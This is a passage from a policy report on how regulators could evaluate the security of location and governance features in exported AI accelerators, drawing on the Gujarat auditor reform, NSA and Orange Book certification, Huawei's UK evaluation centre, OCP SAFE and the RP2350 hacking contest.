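At plants left under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the pollution standard, many of them just below the limit. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites, presumably because the plants expected the regulator to learn the truth.

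Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The result held when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so it was not simply due to the reform bringing in better auditors. The same firms reported more honestly when someone else chose and paid them and might check their work.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, if auditors were only paid more, plants could still bribe them, and with back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get hired again.

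### What carries over to chip laboratories

In Gujarat, accreditation, rotation and the threat of expulsion did little while plants could choose their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements. Regulators would probably try these same safeguards first. A regulator certifying accelerators could instead charge each vendor a fee, pay laboratories from the pooled fees and assign them at random. Vendors would still pay for the testing, but laboratories would not gain work by being lenient.

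Random assignment would be weaker for chips, because only a few laboratories could attack a modern accelerator at AVA_VAN.5. If there were three, each vendor would get the same laboratory again every few years and might still want to stay on good terms with it. Vendors would also object to handing their designs to a laboratory they hadn't chosen, and some laboratories may have conflicts of interest, such as consulting work for a rival.

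Gujarat's auditors often invented readings or skipped measurements, whereas the laboratories that missed TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK may have worked honestly but looked in the wrong place. Paying those laboratories differently would not have helped them know where to look, but it could have given them more time to look if a fixed fee removed the pressure to finish cheaply.

The hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy is paying auditors for accuracy. A second visit can measure the true pollution level, so the pay formula could reward auditors whose readings came close to it. When a laboratory reports that it found no way into a chip, a second laboratory's failure to find one doesn't prove the first was right.

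### Sending the same chip to two laboratories

A back-check would still be useful, even without a true answer. The regulator could send identical chips to two laboratories without telling either about the other. The laboratories would know whose chip it was, but not which evaluations were checks. Repeating one evaluation in five, as in Gujarat, would add about 20% to the total cost, or $100,000 per evaluation if each cost $500,000.

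The first result would be a measure of how much scores depend on the laboratory. Suppose the difference between two laboratories' scores for the same chip has a standard deviation of 5 points. Equally strong chips sent to different laboratories would then often score 5 points apart, and sometimes 10. A gap of 4 points between two vendors' chips would be almost no evidence of which was harder to defeat. A regulator that wanted to detect differences this small would have to send both chips to the same laboratory.

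Measuring how much laboratories disagree takes many pairs of evaluations. If ten pairs gave a typical difference of 5 points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 9. Four or five vendors, each releasing a new chip every year or two, would take several years to supply ten pairs, even if the regulator repeated every evaluation. The regulator could get an answer sooner by asking laboratories to score the same written descriptions of attacks separately, but that would test only their scoring, not their ability to find attacks.

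Two searches of the same chip also give a rough estimate of what both missed. If one laboratory finds a flaws, the other finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is

a × b / c

If one laboratory finds 6 flaws, another finds 4, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 4 / 3 = 8. The laboratories have found 7 different flaws between them, so about one remains to be found. The formula assumes that they search independently. Laboratories working through the same list of attacks tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws like EUCLEAK that neither laboratory would think to look for.

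Planting flaws would test more directly how well a laboratory finds them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this with a root of trust built from an open design on a programmable chip. No vendor would then know about the flaw, so none could warn the laboratory. If a laboratory missed 3 of 10 planted flaws, its true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so ranking laboratories would take dozens of planted flaws. But a laboratory that missed 8 of 10 would clearly need attention. The results could also be used to pay laboratories for accuracy, which otherwise requires a true value that the regulator doesn't have.

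### Accredited auditors for chip exports

Some of the same questions apply to private export auditors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited third-party auditors could help BIS check exported chips, since the agency has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, which they think would not fully close the shortfall. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. They refer readers to Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* for a fuller proposal.

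Auditors could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, customs filings and warehouse records, inspect data centres, and review how carefully exporters vet their customers. This work needs accountants and investigators more than people who can attack a chip, so accrediting auditors would not give BIS a way to compare how well different vendors' features resist attack. Auditors could still support the laboratories by checking, when they visit a data centre, that every accelerator runs the firmware version a laboratory evaluated.

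If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, the arrangement would resemble Gujarat's before the reform, with far more money at stake. A client could lose its export licence if an auditor found missing chips, and other exporters would hear about it. BIS could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a pool of exporters' fees, and have its own officers repeat some inspections without notice. Repeating a fifth of 500 inspections a year would mean 100 visits.

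Back-checks suit chip audits better than laboratory work because a chip is either in the rack or not. They would have to follow the audit quickly, before an owner could bring chips back or refill the racks. Even with better incentives, a smuggler could deceive an honest auditor with replica servers like those in the Super Micro case. So BIS would have to require auditors to test running machines, and its officers would have to repeat those tests in the back-check.

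## Evaluation by government agencies

When the failure of a device would have grave consequences, a government may have its own engineers test the hardware instead of relying on private laboratories. These engineers do not depend on the vendor for future contracts, and they may know how hostile states attack chips.

### NSA Type 1 certification

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign communications and protects the government's own. It certifies devices for encrypting classified information and calls them Type 1 products. Network encryptors are an example, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. *NSA Type 1 Encryption* (2023), a white paper from the defence supplier Curtiss-Wright, explains that Type 1 products use NSA-approved algorithms, some public and some classified.

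NSA's archived page *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program* describes how the agency evaluated private vendors' communications security products. The vendor filled in a questionnaire and sent a detailed proposal, and NSA reviewed the technology and its market. The evaluation started only after both sides signed a legal agreement. Because its resources were limited, NSA accepted only products of "direct and obvious benefit" to defence customers.

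The detailed requirements are largely secret. According to *Type 1 product*, an unofficial summary on Cryptography Wiki, the evaluation covers cryptography, tamper resistance, stray electromagnetic emissions, and the security of manufacture and distribution. Davis (2019) calls the process "often very lengthy" in *Protecting top-secret data with NSA-approved COTS encryption*, though his employer, Curtiss-Wright, has an interest in promoting the commercial alternative.

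The certificate applies only when the encryptor is "appropriately keyed". The government controls the keys, custodians account for each encryptor by serial number, and arms-export rules restrict who may hold one. If an enemy captures an encryptor, the custodian reports the loss and the government stops using its keys. The holder of an AI accelerator may be the one trying to defeat its controls, so a regulator could copy this arrangement only where inspectors can visit. For instance, an auditor could load a new location key every year. A smuggled chip would then stop passing checks within a year, even if nobody had noticed it was missing.

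Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes a looser approach for telecoms operators. Its *Vendor Security Assessment* combines the vendor's own evidence, tests of the vendor's claims and third-party evidence. NCSC warns that this will "always be fallible", since the evidence provides only examples of how a vendor behaves, and recommends recording good and bad practice over many years. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2024) describes a newer British scheme, Principles Based Assurance, in which evaluators can apply for "Trusted Lab" status and vendors commission reports from them. In both cases, the agency sets the method and leaves much of the testing to others.

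### The Orange Book

The US government once tested the security of commercial computers. In 1981 the Defense Department set up a centre for this inside NSA, and in August 1983 the centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book. The classes ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, which required a formally verified design.

Having one evaluator made rival products easier to compare. An early draft of the Orange Book named IBM's access-control product RACF as a candidate for C2. In 1984 RACF got only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones, while a competing product that did so got C2. But Lipner, who reviewed the book before publication and later led secure development at Microsoft, recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that vendors complained about evaluators making up interpretations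 for unusual designs and demanding documents that the book didn't require. An online forum about what the criteria meant collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Evaluators of accelerators would face similar disputes, since vendors will probably build their location checks in different ways.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) called the programme's testing of finished products "very time consuming" and said it delayed their arrival on the market. According to the *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998), published by the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, the NSA unit that did the evaluations, a C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year after a product passed a preliminary review, and higher classes took longer. Vendors were advised to schedule that review eight months before release, so even a well-timed evaluation would end about four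 months after the product went on sale.

The programme was slow, and it evaluated few products at the higher classes. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, only 15 of them at B2 or above. He attributes the shortage at the higher classes largely to weak demand, and Digital Equipment cancelled the last such evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 for lack of a market. A law that made certification a condition of export would remove the problem of weak demand for accelerators. The programme also accepted only US vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes, and American companies had to go through two evaluations.

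By January 1998, NSA and NIST were preparing to move the evaluation of products at B1 and below to accredited commercial laboratories, which would charge vendors a fee. The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book the following year. Evaluations remained slow at first, and an industry speaker quoted in FCW's *GAO* (2006) said that 10 to 18 months was common. Today, evaluations in the US scheme, which NSA runs as the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180.

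Some of that gain probably came from examining products less thoroughly. Lipner says that the Common Criteria countries eventually decided that detailed design reviews brought no benefit and switched to narrow tests of specified features. The 180-day limit is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory could finish an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation of an accelerator in that time.

### Two layers of commercial products

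NSA has since begun protecting classified data with products that commercial laboratories have tested. Its programme, Commercial Solutions for Classified, dates to at least August 2012, when NSA's *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* set out a design for linking separate sites. Data travels through two encryption tunnels, one inside the other, so an eavesdropper who finds a flaw in the outer product still has to defeat the inner one.

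NSA writes the designs, which name no vendor. Laboratories test the individual products against protection profiles. Customers choose products from an approved list, build the system and register it with NSA. NSA takes responsibility for the risk in the design, and an official on the customer's side is responsible for following it. On its current information page, NSA says that government users must consider this programme first, but that the programme has not replaced Type 1.

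The two layers normally come from different manufacturers. One manufacturer may supply both if it documents how they differ in cryptographic hardware, operating system, software libraries and development teams, and shows that the supply chain is no riskier than with two manufacturers. NSA decides whether the layers are independent enough and requires their code to be significantly different.

A second layer also helps when the certifier makes a mistake. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) examined two network-access products from Ivanti. The laboratory finished its reports in December 2023, and Ivanti disclosed five flaws over the next two months, some of which attackers were already exploiting. NIAP certified both products on 23 February 2024. Its officials believed that Ivanti had fixed the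 first four flaws, but they had missed the fifth, disclosed 15 days before certification. A second tunnel from another manufacturer would still have given customers some protection.

### Two location checks on one accelerator

A regulator could similarly require two location checks and accept a chip only if it passes both. Suppose, for illustration, that flaws let evaders defeat each check on 10% of days. If the flaws are independent, evaders can defeat both checks on about 1% of days. But if both checks sign their replies with the same root of trust, and evaders can also defeat that on 5% of days, they get through on about 6% of days, mostly because of the shared root.

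The checks would therefore need separate roots of trust, designed by different teams. This should work fairly well against firmware flaws but less well against physical attacks, because an evader who has opened the package to extract one key has already done some of the work of extracting the second. The evader's costs would also only add up, so if each check cost $3,000 a chip to defeat, defeating both would cost at most $6,000. If each check independently rejected 1% of honest chips by mistake, the pair would reject almost 2%.

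Two timing checks would still share a weakness, because a private fibre line could make both replies arrive sooner. A second check that used different evidence or equipment would be better. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for verifying AI agreements. One uses features inside the chip, where untrusted suppliers are a serious problem. Another uses external devices that both sides have vetted and that could be added to existing chips. For location, an external device from another company would be more independent of the GPU vendor than a second check inside the GPU. But it would have to be bound to the GPU, or an evader could leave it behind and move the chip.

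### Agencies compared with commercial laboratories

The table below compares the two routes. The figure for the US scheme's output comes from its director's slides, *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025).

| | Government agency | Commercial laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers it can imitate | Hostile states, using classified knowledge | Skilled attackers using methods known in the industry |
| Output | 76 Orange Book evaluations in 15 years | More than 250 products in the US scheme |
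| Time | About a year for C2 or B1 | 90 to 180 days for light US evaluations; 10 to 18 months common in 2006 |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, plus the vendor's cost of preparing | Vendor |
| Published results | Detailed reports under the Orange Book; very little for Type 1 | Certificate, security target and summary report |
| Foreign buyers | May distrust the agency | May have a laboratory in their own country |

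Capacity matters less for accelerators than the table suggests, because there are few of them. If five vendors each released one chip a year, an agency would have to evaluate five a year, the Orange Book programme's average. If an accelerator took ten times the three person-months that ENISA suggests for a new smartcard chip, evaluating five a year would take 150 person-months, or about a dozen people working full-time. At an assumed $400,000 a year per person, including overheads, this would cost $5 million a year before equipment, or about 1% of the $450 million requested for BIS. The agency would probably find it harder to recruit a dozen people who can attack a modern accelerator than to fund their salaries.

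Secrecy makes an agency's evaluation more realistic but its results harder to use. If the NSA defeated a chip's governance feature with a classified technique, it might not be able to tell the vendor how, so the vendor could not fix the flaw or dispute the score. If the agency published the cost of finding and repeating the attack, but not the method, a regulator could at least compare vendors.

Foreign buyers have reason to be wary of evaluations by an agency that also breaks hardware, because it might find a flaw and keep it secret for its own use. In 2013, NIST advised people to stop using a random-number generator it had standardised, after press reports based on leaked documents suggested that NSA had weakened the generator. The National Research Council noted that vendors, in turn, might not want to reveal their designs to foreign evaluators.

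BIS wants evidence that a location check resists attempts by the chip's owner to defeat it, and a US agency could test that. The buyer's own government, or a laboratory the buyer trusts, could test whether the check spies on or disables the chip, which is the owner's concern.

### Which US body could evaluate accelerators

BIS would be the natural body to set the requirement and decide which certificates count, since it licenses the exports, but evaluating chips would be a new kind of work for an agency that is already short of money.

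NIST already accredits laboratories and writes their test methods. Its hardware programme plans some relevant research, including on ways to estimate how much a chip's power use reveals about its secrets. According to NIST, engineers can currently measure this accurately only after manufacture, using millions of recordings. Better tools would help laboratories compare chips, but the programme's stated role does not include attacking products.

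NSA has the strongest experience in attacking hardware, but it doesn't publish its budget, so outsiders can't judge its spare capacity. The law may limit its role. In 1998, its evaluation unit said that the law barred the unit from directly evaluating products not intended to protect classified information. An accelerator in a Malaysian cloud company's data centre doesn't protect American classified information, so if that limit still applies, Congress would have to lift it or let NSA work on behalf of BIS.

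The Energy Department's national laboratories are less obvious candidates. Sandia designs and makes microelectronics for nuclear weapons, so it has staff who understand both chips and tampering. Other national laboratories have run supercomputers with AMD, Intel and Nvidia accelerators, which would let them compare meters on the same job without buying new machines. Evaluating commercial products for export would be a new task for them and need its own funding.

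BIS could sensibly set the requirement, NIST define the measurements, and NSA or Sandia attack the roots of trust, while commercial laboratories test the rest of each chip. The agencies might take time to agree on this division. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a "bureaucratic turf war" over computer security in the Orange Book era, when officials also considered putting the evaluation centre in the agency that is now NIST.

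### A jointly staffed international evaluator

Countries are least willing to accept one another's evaluations at the high grades that governance features would need. In 1991, the National Research Council reported that NSA staff thought mutual recognition might work up to about the Orange Book's B1 grade, but not above. Countries could carry out the most demanding evaluations together. Evaluators from cooperating governments took part in some Orange Book evaluations, and Argentina and Brazil have long had a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear sites.

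A joint evaluator for AI chips could pick chips at random from each vendor's production and have a mixed team of government experts work through an agreed set of attacks. Each government's experts would then take some of the chips home and try their own methods in private. They would report only whether they succeeded and, if so, the cost of the first success and of each later one. The certificate would show the lowest costs any team reported, so one honest and capable team would be enough to expose a weak chip.

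A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty could have its team hide a flaw in accelerators it owned, then use the flaw later. The evaluator should therefore include experts from countries with few accelerators, which would gain less from cheating and more from catching others. The teams would also need to confirm that the chips on sale match the design they examined. One way would be to compare a scan of a chip with its circuit description, but Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

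## Giving evaluators access to secret chip designs

Evaluators will usually find more flaws in an accelerator if the vendor shows them the design. Suppose a chip has a leftover test command that unlocks its key store when it receives one particular 64-bit value. A tester trying a billion values a second would need almost 600 years to get through them all, but an engineer reading the circuit description might notice the command in an afternoon.

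Evaluators can miss flaws even when they have access to a chip's design. Those who evaluated Infineon's security chips could read the designs but missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK, which Roche found from outside the company.

### What each level of access can show

| Access | What evaluators receive | What they can show | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chips bought on the open market and public documents | Whether known attacks work, and what an outsider has to spend | Hidden commands and faults that rarely appear |
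| Partial | Interface documents and firmware source code | Whether the firmware handles keys and challenges properly | Circuits that differ from their documentation |
| Full | Circuit description, layout, firmware source, build tools and special samples | Whether any path leads from the key to an output, and where a physical attack would do most damage | Attacks nobody thinks of, and changes made at the factory |

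A laboratory that tests without the design can buy its chips anonymously and measure how long an attack takes an outsider. With full access, it has to guess how much longer the attack would have taken without the documents, and that guess affects the attack score, which gives points for knowledge the vendor keeps secret.

A laboratory could test how hard a chip is to defeat with and without its design by working in two stages. One team would attack the chip without the design and record its effort, then receive the design and continue. If the attack took six months without the design and two weeks with it, the chip's protection would depend mostly on secrecy, and an evader could remove most of that protection by bribing one engineer for the design.

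### What vendors fear, and existing safeguards

Vendors worry that a rival could learn from a circuit description how their chips achieve their performance. They also worry that a foreign state could steal the design or search it for flaws to keep for its own use, and that a leak would save evaders the work of finding an attack. The worry about evaders is a poor reason to refuse access, since a feature that is safe only while its design stays secret is already weak. The worry about rivals is more reasonable, but it mostly concerns the computing circuits, which an evaluator hardly needs to see to test a feature that checks a chip's location.

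Non-disclosure agreements, the usual safeguard, work fairly well against carelessness, because a laboratory that leaked designs would lose its clients, but they would not stop a spy on its staff. Vendors can therefore keep the files in a secure room on their own site and let evaluators read them there. Certification bodies can audit how a laboratory stores and destroys what it receives. A laboratory can also write a confidential report for the vendor and a short public one.

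Few laboratories can attack a modern accelerator, so one might hold several vendors' designs at once, and a single break-in could expose them all. US export rules also cover technology for developing advanced chips, so a vendor may need a licence to show a design to some foreign evaluators.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury is probably the best-documented case of a vendor letting a suspicious government examine its products. It opened in November 2010 to manage the risk of using the Chinese company's equipment in Britain's telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, and NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, directed its work. From 2014 an oversight board supervised it, with NCSC's chief executive as chair and a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair.

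Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort while they waited for it, typically for six months, and the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that one recruit failed the vetting and had to leave. Government security teams judged the building secure enough for the centre's work, and Huawei approved it to hold all of the company's source code. In 2018, about 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telecoms operators.

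The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) summarises the firm's audit for 2020, which found the controls effective but noted that six of nine hardware deliveries from Huawei were late. The board accepted that the delays had done no harm. But a contractual matter had also limited which products NCSC could choose for the centre to examine, and the board insisted that nothing should restrict that choice.

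The centre's most important finding for chip evaluation was that it could not link the source code it read to the software in the networks. A build process turns source code into the binary file that a device runs. If nobody can repeat the build and get an equivalent binary, a reviewer may be reading code that differs from what operators have installed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* gave only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, and Computer Weekly quoted the lack of this link as the reason.

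A year later the problem remained. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei supplied four products for a test of the link, but its build process was too disorderly for the test to work on a useful scale. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre had managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions they did not have. NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

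The board also found it hard to be confident that different deployments of similar Huawei equipment were "broadly equivalently secure", even though a full-time evaluation centre had been reading Huawei's code for eight years. Comparing several vendors would be harder still unless each could show which design its products contain.

Persistence brought some progress. In 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that the centre could link to source code, and it promised to do the same for all its official releases of telecoms network products sold in Britain from that December. But the board warned that linking code to a product does not assure that the code is good, and it saw no overall improvement in quality that year.

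City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual report since 2021, though the centre's work continued. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with what it calls stronger departmental governance, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. To keep its results public, a chip regulator would need a legal duty to publish them.

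### Matching a reviewed design to the chips on sale

Firmware on an accelerator raises the same problem as Huawei's software, but attestation makes part of it easier to solve. A laboratory could build the firmware from the reviewed source code, calculate its fingerprint and compare that with the value the vendor gives for approved firmware. Attestation would then show whether each chip in use runs the reviewed version. The two builds must be identical, because changing a single bit changes the fingerprint. HCSEC accepted builds that were equivalent but not identical, so a chip vendor would need a more reproducible build process than the one the centre was trying to achieve.

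The circuits are harder to check. Engineers write a circuit description, software turns it into a list of connected components and then into a physical layout, and a factory makes the chips from the layout. A laboratory could run standard design tools on the vendor's machines to check that the component list matches the description and that the layout matches the list, but no software can check what the factory made.

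To check a manufactured chip against its design, a laboratory can strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip. It can show that the wiring in the photographed area matches the layout, but not that other chips are the same. It can also miss a change to a transistor's doping (the impurities that set its electrical behaviour), because such a change leaves the wiring intact. The factory or vendor programs some settings into each chip after manufacture, such as whether test access is open, so two chips with identical wiring can differ in how easy they are to attack.

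The number of chips to image depends on what the laboratory suspects. A change to the masks, the templates that print the circuits, reaches every chip made from them, so a few chips from each set of masks would be enough. If only some chips had been altered, the laboratory would need a random sample of 29 if a tenth were altered and about 300 if 1% were, the same numbers an inspector needs to find fake servers. At $30,000 a chip, imaging would destroy about $870,000 worth of accelerators in the smaller sample and $9 million worth in the larger.

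Comparing chips without opening them is cheaper than imaging their wiring. A laboratory can measure the power draw and timing of many chips and look for any that behave differently. But a change present in every chip won't stand out, and ordinary manufacturing differences can hide a small change. The two methods work better together, because the laboratory could measure a few chips, image them to confirm that their wiring matches the design, and use the measurements as a reference for chips it buys later. Inspectors who don't trust the steps that turn the circuit description into a layout would still have to match a scan directly to the description, which is an unsolved problem.

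### The Open Compute Project's reviews of device firmware

The Open Compute Project, a nonprofit that shares data-centre hardware designs, launched a review programme called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) in 2023 with Microsoft and Google. Previously, each data-centre company commissioned its own audits of the devices it bought, and Microsoft explained that only that company got the assurance. Under SAFE, approved reviewers examine a device once, and any buyer can read a short report.

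The reviewers are private security firms, including Atredis Partners (one of the first three), NCC Group and IOActive. A review starts with a threat model, which states what the device has to protect and from whom. It ends with a confidential full report for the client and a digitally signed short one for publication, according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026). When the vendor changes the firmware, reviewers can examine just the changes.

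NCC Group stresses that a SAFE review has no pass or fail result, and that the programme gives assurance only that someone carried out a review in a standard way. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, published by Semiconductor Engineering, adds that SAFE gave vendors no guidance on what to build. The Open Compute Project supplied that guidance in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for specific kinds of device.

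The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* covers GPUs and other accelerators, but it is unclear which accelerator vendors take part. One published report concerns the memory maker SK hynix. Another covers Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) to assess over two months. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the Caliptra project, so accelerator vendors helped to design the block under review, but the review does not cover how any accelerator uses it.

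SAFE would be a good starting point for checking governance firmware, because it already has approved reviewers, signed reports and a way of handling updates. But it serves data-centre operators, who want devices that outsiders can't compromise, and a governance feature may have to resist the operator. Two vendors with SAFE reports may also have shown their reviewers quite different amounts of their designs, because IOActive recommends that reviewers "ideally" read the circuit description of a root of trust as well as testing it physically.

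### Showing evaluators less of the design

Machine-checked proofs could reduce how much of a design evaluators have to see. A proof tool takes a circuit description and a property, such as "no sequence of commands sends the signing key to an output". It either proves that the property holds for every input or finds a case that violates it. The tool could find the hidden 64-bit command without trying the values one by one. A laboratory could run it on the vendor's computers and leave with only the property and the result.

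A regulator could require the same properties from every vendor, which would make these results unusually easy to compare. But whole accelerators are far too large to verify this way, so the proofs would probably cover only the root of trust and a few connections. Someone who knows each design would have to express the properties in terms of that design, and a mistake there could make the proof worthless. The tool also examines a mathematical model, so it would not detect a key leaking through the chip's power use. The vendor could also load a design with fewer flaws than the one it manufactures. To guard against this, the laboratory could record a fingerprint of the files and check that the layout sent to the factory was produced from them.

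Evaluators could also do all their work on the vendor's premises, with rules about what they may take away. This protects the design well, but it lets the vendor see which parts interest the evaluators, and a vendor who vets the report might remove embarrassing results as well as secrets. Under a fair rule, the vendor could remove technical details but not scores or the number of flaws, and the certification body would receive both the original and the edited report.

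A vendor can avoid most of these arrangements by publishing only the governance part of its design, as Caliptra's developers did. That part contributes nothing to computing speed, so publishing it would reveal little that helps rivals. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop thoroughly vetted open designs for this purpose. But the smartcard scoring rules discourage publication. If X's vendor published the closely guarded files that an attacker needs, X would lose 6 of its 31 points and no longer qualify for AVA_VAN.5. A regulator could prevent this by asking for every score to exclude the knowledge points.

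### Unequal access and a minimum disclosure rule

Suppose A's and B's chips each contain ten flaws. A gives the laboratory its full design, and the laboratory finds eight. B provides only interface documents, and the laboratory finds three. Both vendors fix what the laboratory found, so A's chip has two flaws left and B's has seven, yet B's chip would look safer to anyone comparing the reports. The laboratory can't correct for this, because nobody knows how many flaws full access to B's design would have revealed.

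Britain's telecoms policy had this imbalance. NCSC said in its 2020 analysis of US sanctions that Huawei was the only vendor with which it had agreed an arrangement of this kind. The public therefore read about several hundred problems in Huawei's products in a single year but had no comparable count for its rivals. NCSC argued that Britain was safer for knowing about the defects.

A minimum disclosure rule would make every vendor show the laboratory at least the same things:

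- the circuit description, layout, firmware source code and build tools for every part whose failure could change the reported location or metered total;
- interface documents for the rest of the accelerator;
- chips from ordinary production, as well as special samples with some protections switched off.

The laboratory would set delivery deadlines and publish a list of anything that arrived late or not at all. A vendor that fell short could still get a certificate, but only a low-grade one that stated how much access the laboratory had. Some vendors license blocks from suppliers that they have no right to show anyone, so the suppliers would have to send those designs directly to the laboratory. The laboratory should also report the flaws it found separately from those that remain after repairs, so that a vendor who volunteered more than the minimum would not look worse for it.

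US law would need to go further than the June amendment to support such a rule. The House text lets the Secretary of Commerce require chip designers to supply "essential information" about their security mechanisms, but for keeping a record of exported chips. It would be a stretch to read this as a power to demand circuit descriptions. The amendment also calls for research into sharing information about the mechanisms while protecting confidential intellectual property, but no clause gives evaluators access to designs. Congress could still give the Bureau of Industry and Security considerable leverage by letting it make disclosure a condition of export. Huawei presumably opened its source code to a centre under British direction because it wanted to keep selling to British operators.

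## Bug bounties and public hacking contests as evidence

A public reward can attract anyone who owns a chip to attack it, whereas a laboratory assigns a few evaluators. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report, and a hacking contest is a bounty with a set goal and usually a deadline. Vendors mostly use them to find and fix flaws. Some security economists have also proposed using the size of the reward to measure a product's strength, which would give a regulator a figure in dollars instead of points.

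### What a claimed or unclaimed reward shows

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defines the "cost to break" a product as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. If somebody sells a working attack for $50,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it at that price, so the cost to break is at most $50,000. If a standing offer of $50,000 attracts no sellers, the cost is probably higher, because anyone who could find an attack for less would profit by claiming the reward.

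A company whose reward for attacking its own product remains unclaimed can therefore show that the product is stronger than a rival's by buying an attack on the rival's for less. The comparison holds only until the rival fixes the flaw. Schechter points out that buying an attack doesn't require the manufacturer's consent. A regulator could offer rewards for attacks on every vendor's accelerators, even if one vendor refused to show its design to a laboratory.

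An unclaimed, well-publicised reward suggests that finding an attack costs more than the reward, if capable people knew of the offer and had no better buyer. Even then, the reward overstates what a searcher could expect to earn. Someone who expects to win with probability p should start searching only if

p × R > c

where R is the reward and c is the cost of the search. With a single prize of $20,000 and a one-in-four chance of winning it, only a search costing less than $5,000 is worthwhile. If nobody claims that prize, the evidence is that an attack costs more than $5,000, which is much weaker than the advertised figure suggests.

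*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) examines a bug bounty in which the reward starts low and rises until someone claims it. A researcher who waits for a higher reward risks losing it to someone else who finds the same flaw. Ozment warns that researchers could agree to wait, and recommends keeping the number of participants secret. That would be difficult for accelerators, because few teams could attack one and they probably know each other. If they agreed to wait, the reward eventually claimed might be well above the cost of the attack.

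Rewards also mostly measure the one-off cost of finding an attack, F in the evader's cost model. Schechter suggests that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An evader with 10,000 identical chips can spread the cost much further.

### The Raspberry Pi RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi ran a hacking contest on its RP2350, a small processor for embedded devices. The RP2350 has some of the functions of an accelerator's root of trust, since it checks the signature on its firmware and keeps secrets in permanent memory. The rules in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) required entrants to get past the signature check and read a secret from that memory.

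Raspberry Pi's hacking contest opened on 8 August 2024 with a $10,000 prize and a one-month deadline. Nobody won, so the company doubled the prize and extended the contest to 31 December. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, four attacks had succeeded by then, all requiring physical access to the chip. The rules promised a single prize, but the company paid each of the four winners the full $20,000. Hextree, a security firm hired by Raspberry Pi to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

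The $10,000 prize went unclaimed for the first month, but this may not mean that an attack cost more than that. The company then raised the prize and gave entrants more time, so the result doesn't show which change produced the winners. Marius Muench, one of the four, described his entry as a project of several months, which suggests that one month was too short. Entrants also had reasons other than money. Muench enjoyed the work, and he, Cullen and colleagues later presented all five attacks at an academic conference in *Security through Transparency* (2025). A smuggling ring might therefore have to pay far more than $20,000 to hire people with the same skills.

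The winning attacks also needed very different equipment. One entrant built a laser system on a limited budget. The security firm IOActive used an ion-beam instrument of the kind chip makers use to study failures, and so far its attack recovers only the combined value of neighbouring memory cells. The total of four attacks does not show which would be cheapest to repeat on 10,000 chips.

Raspberry Pi said the results had led it to lower its estimates of how well its fault detectors work, how hard it is to cause several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs. Smartcard laboratories make similar judgements when they award points for expertise and equipment, so a public contest could show that some of their scores are too high. Raspberry Pi has since revised the chip, and according to the electronics magazine Elektor, the A4 revision fixes three of the flaws in the start-up code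 and one in the circuits around the permanent memory. When the company announced the results, it had no fix for two of these flaws in chips it had already sold.

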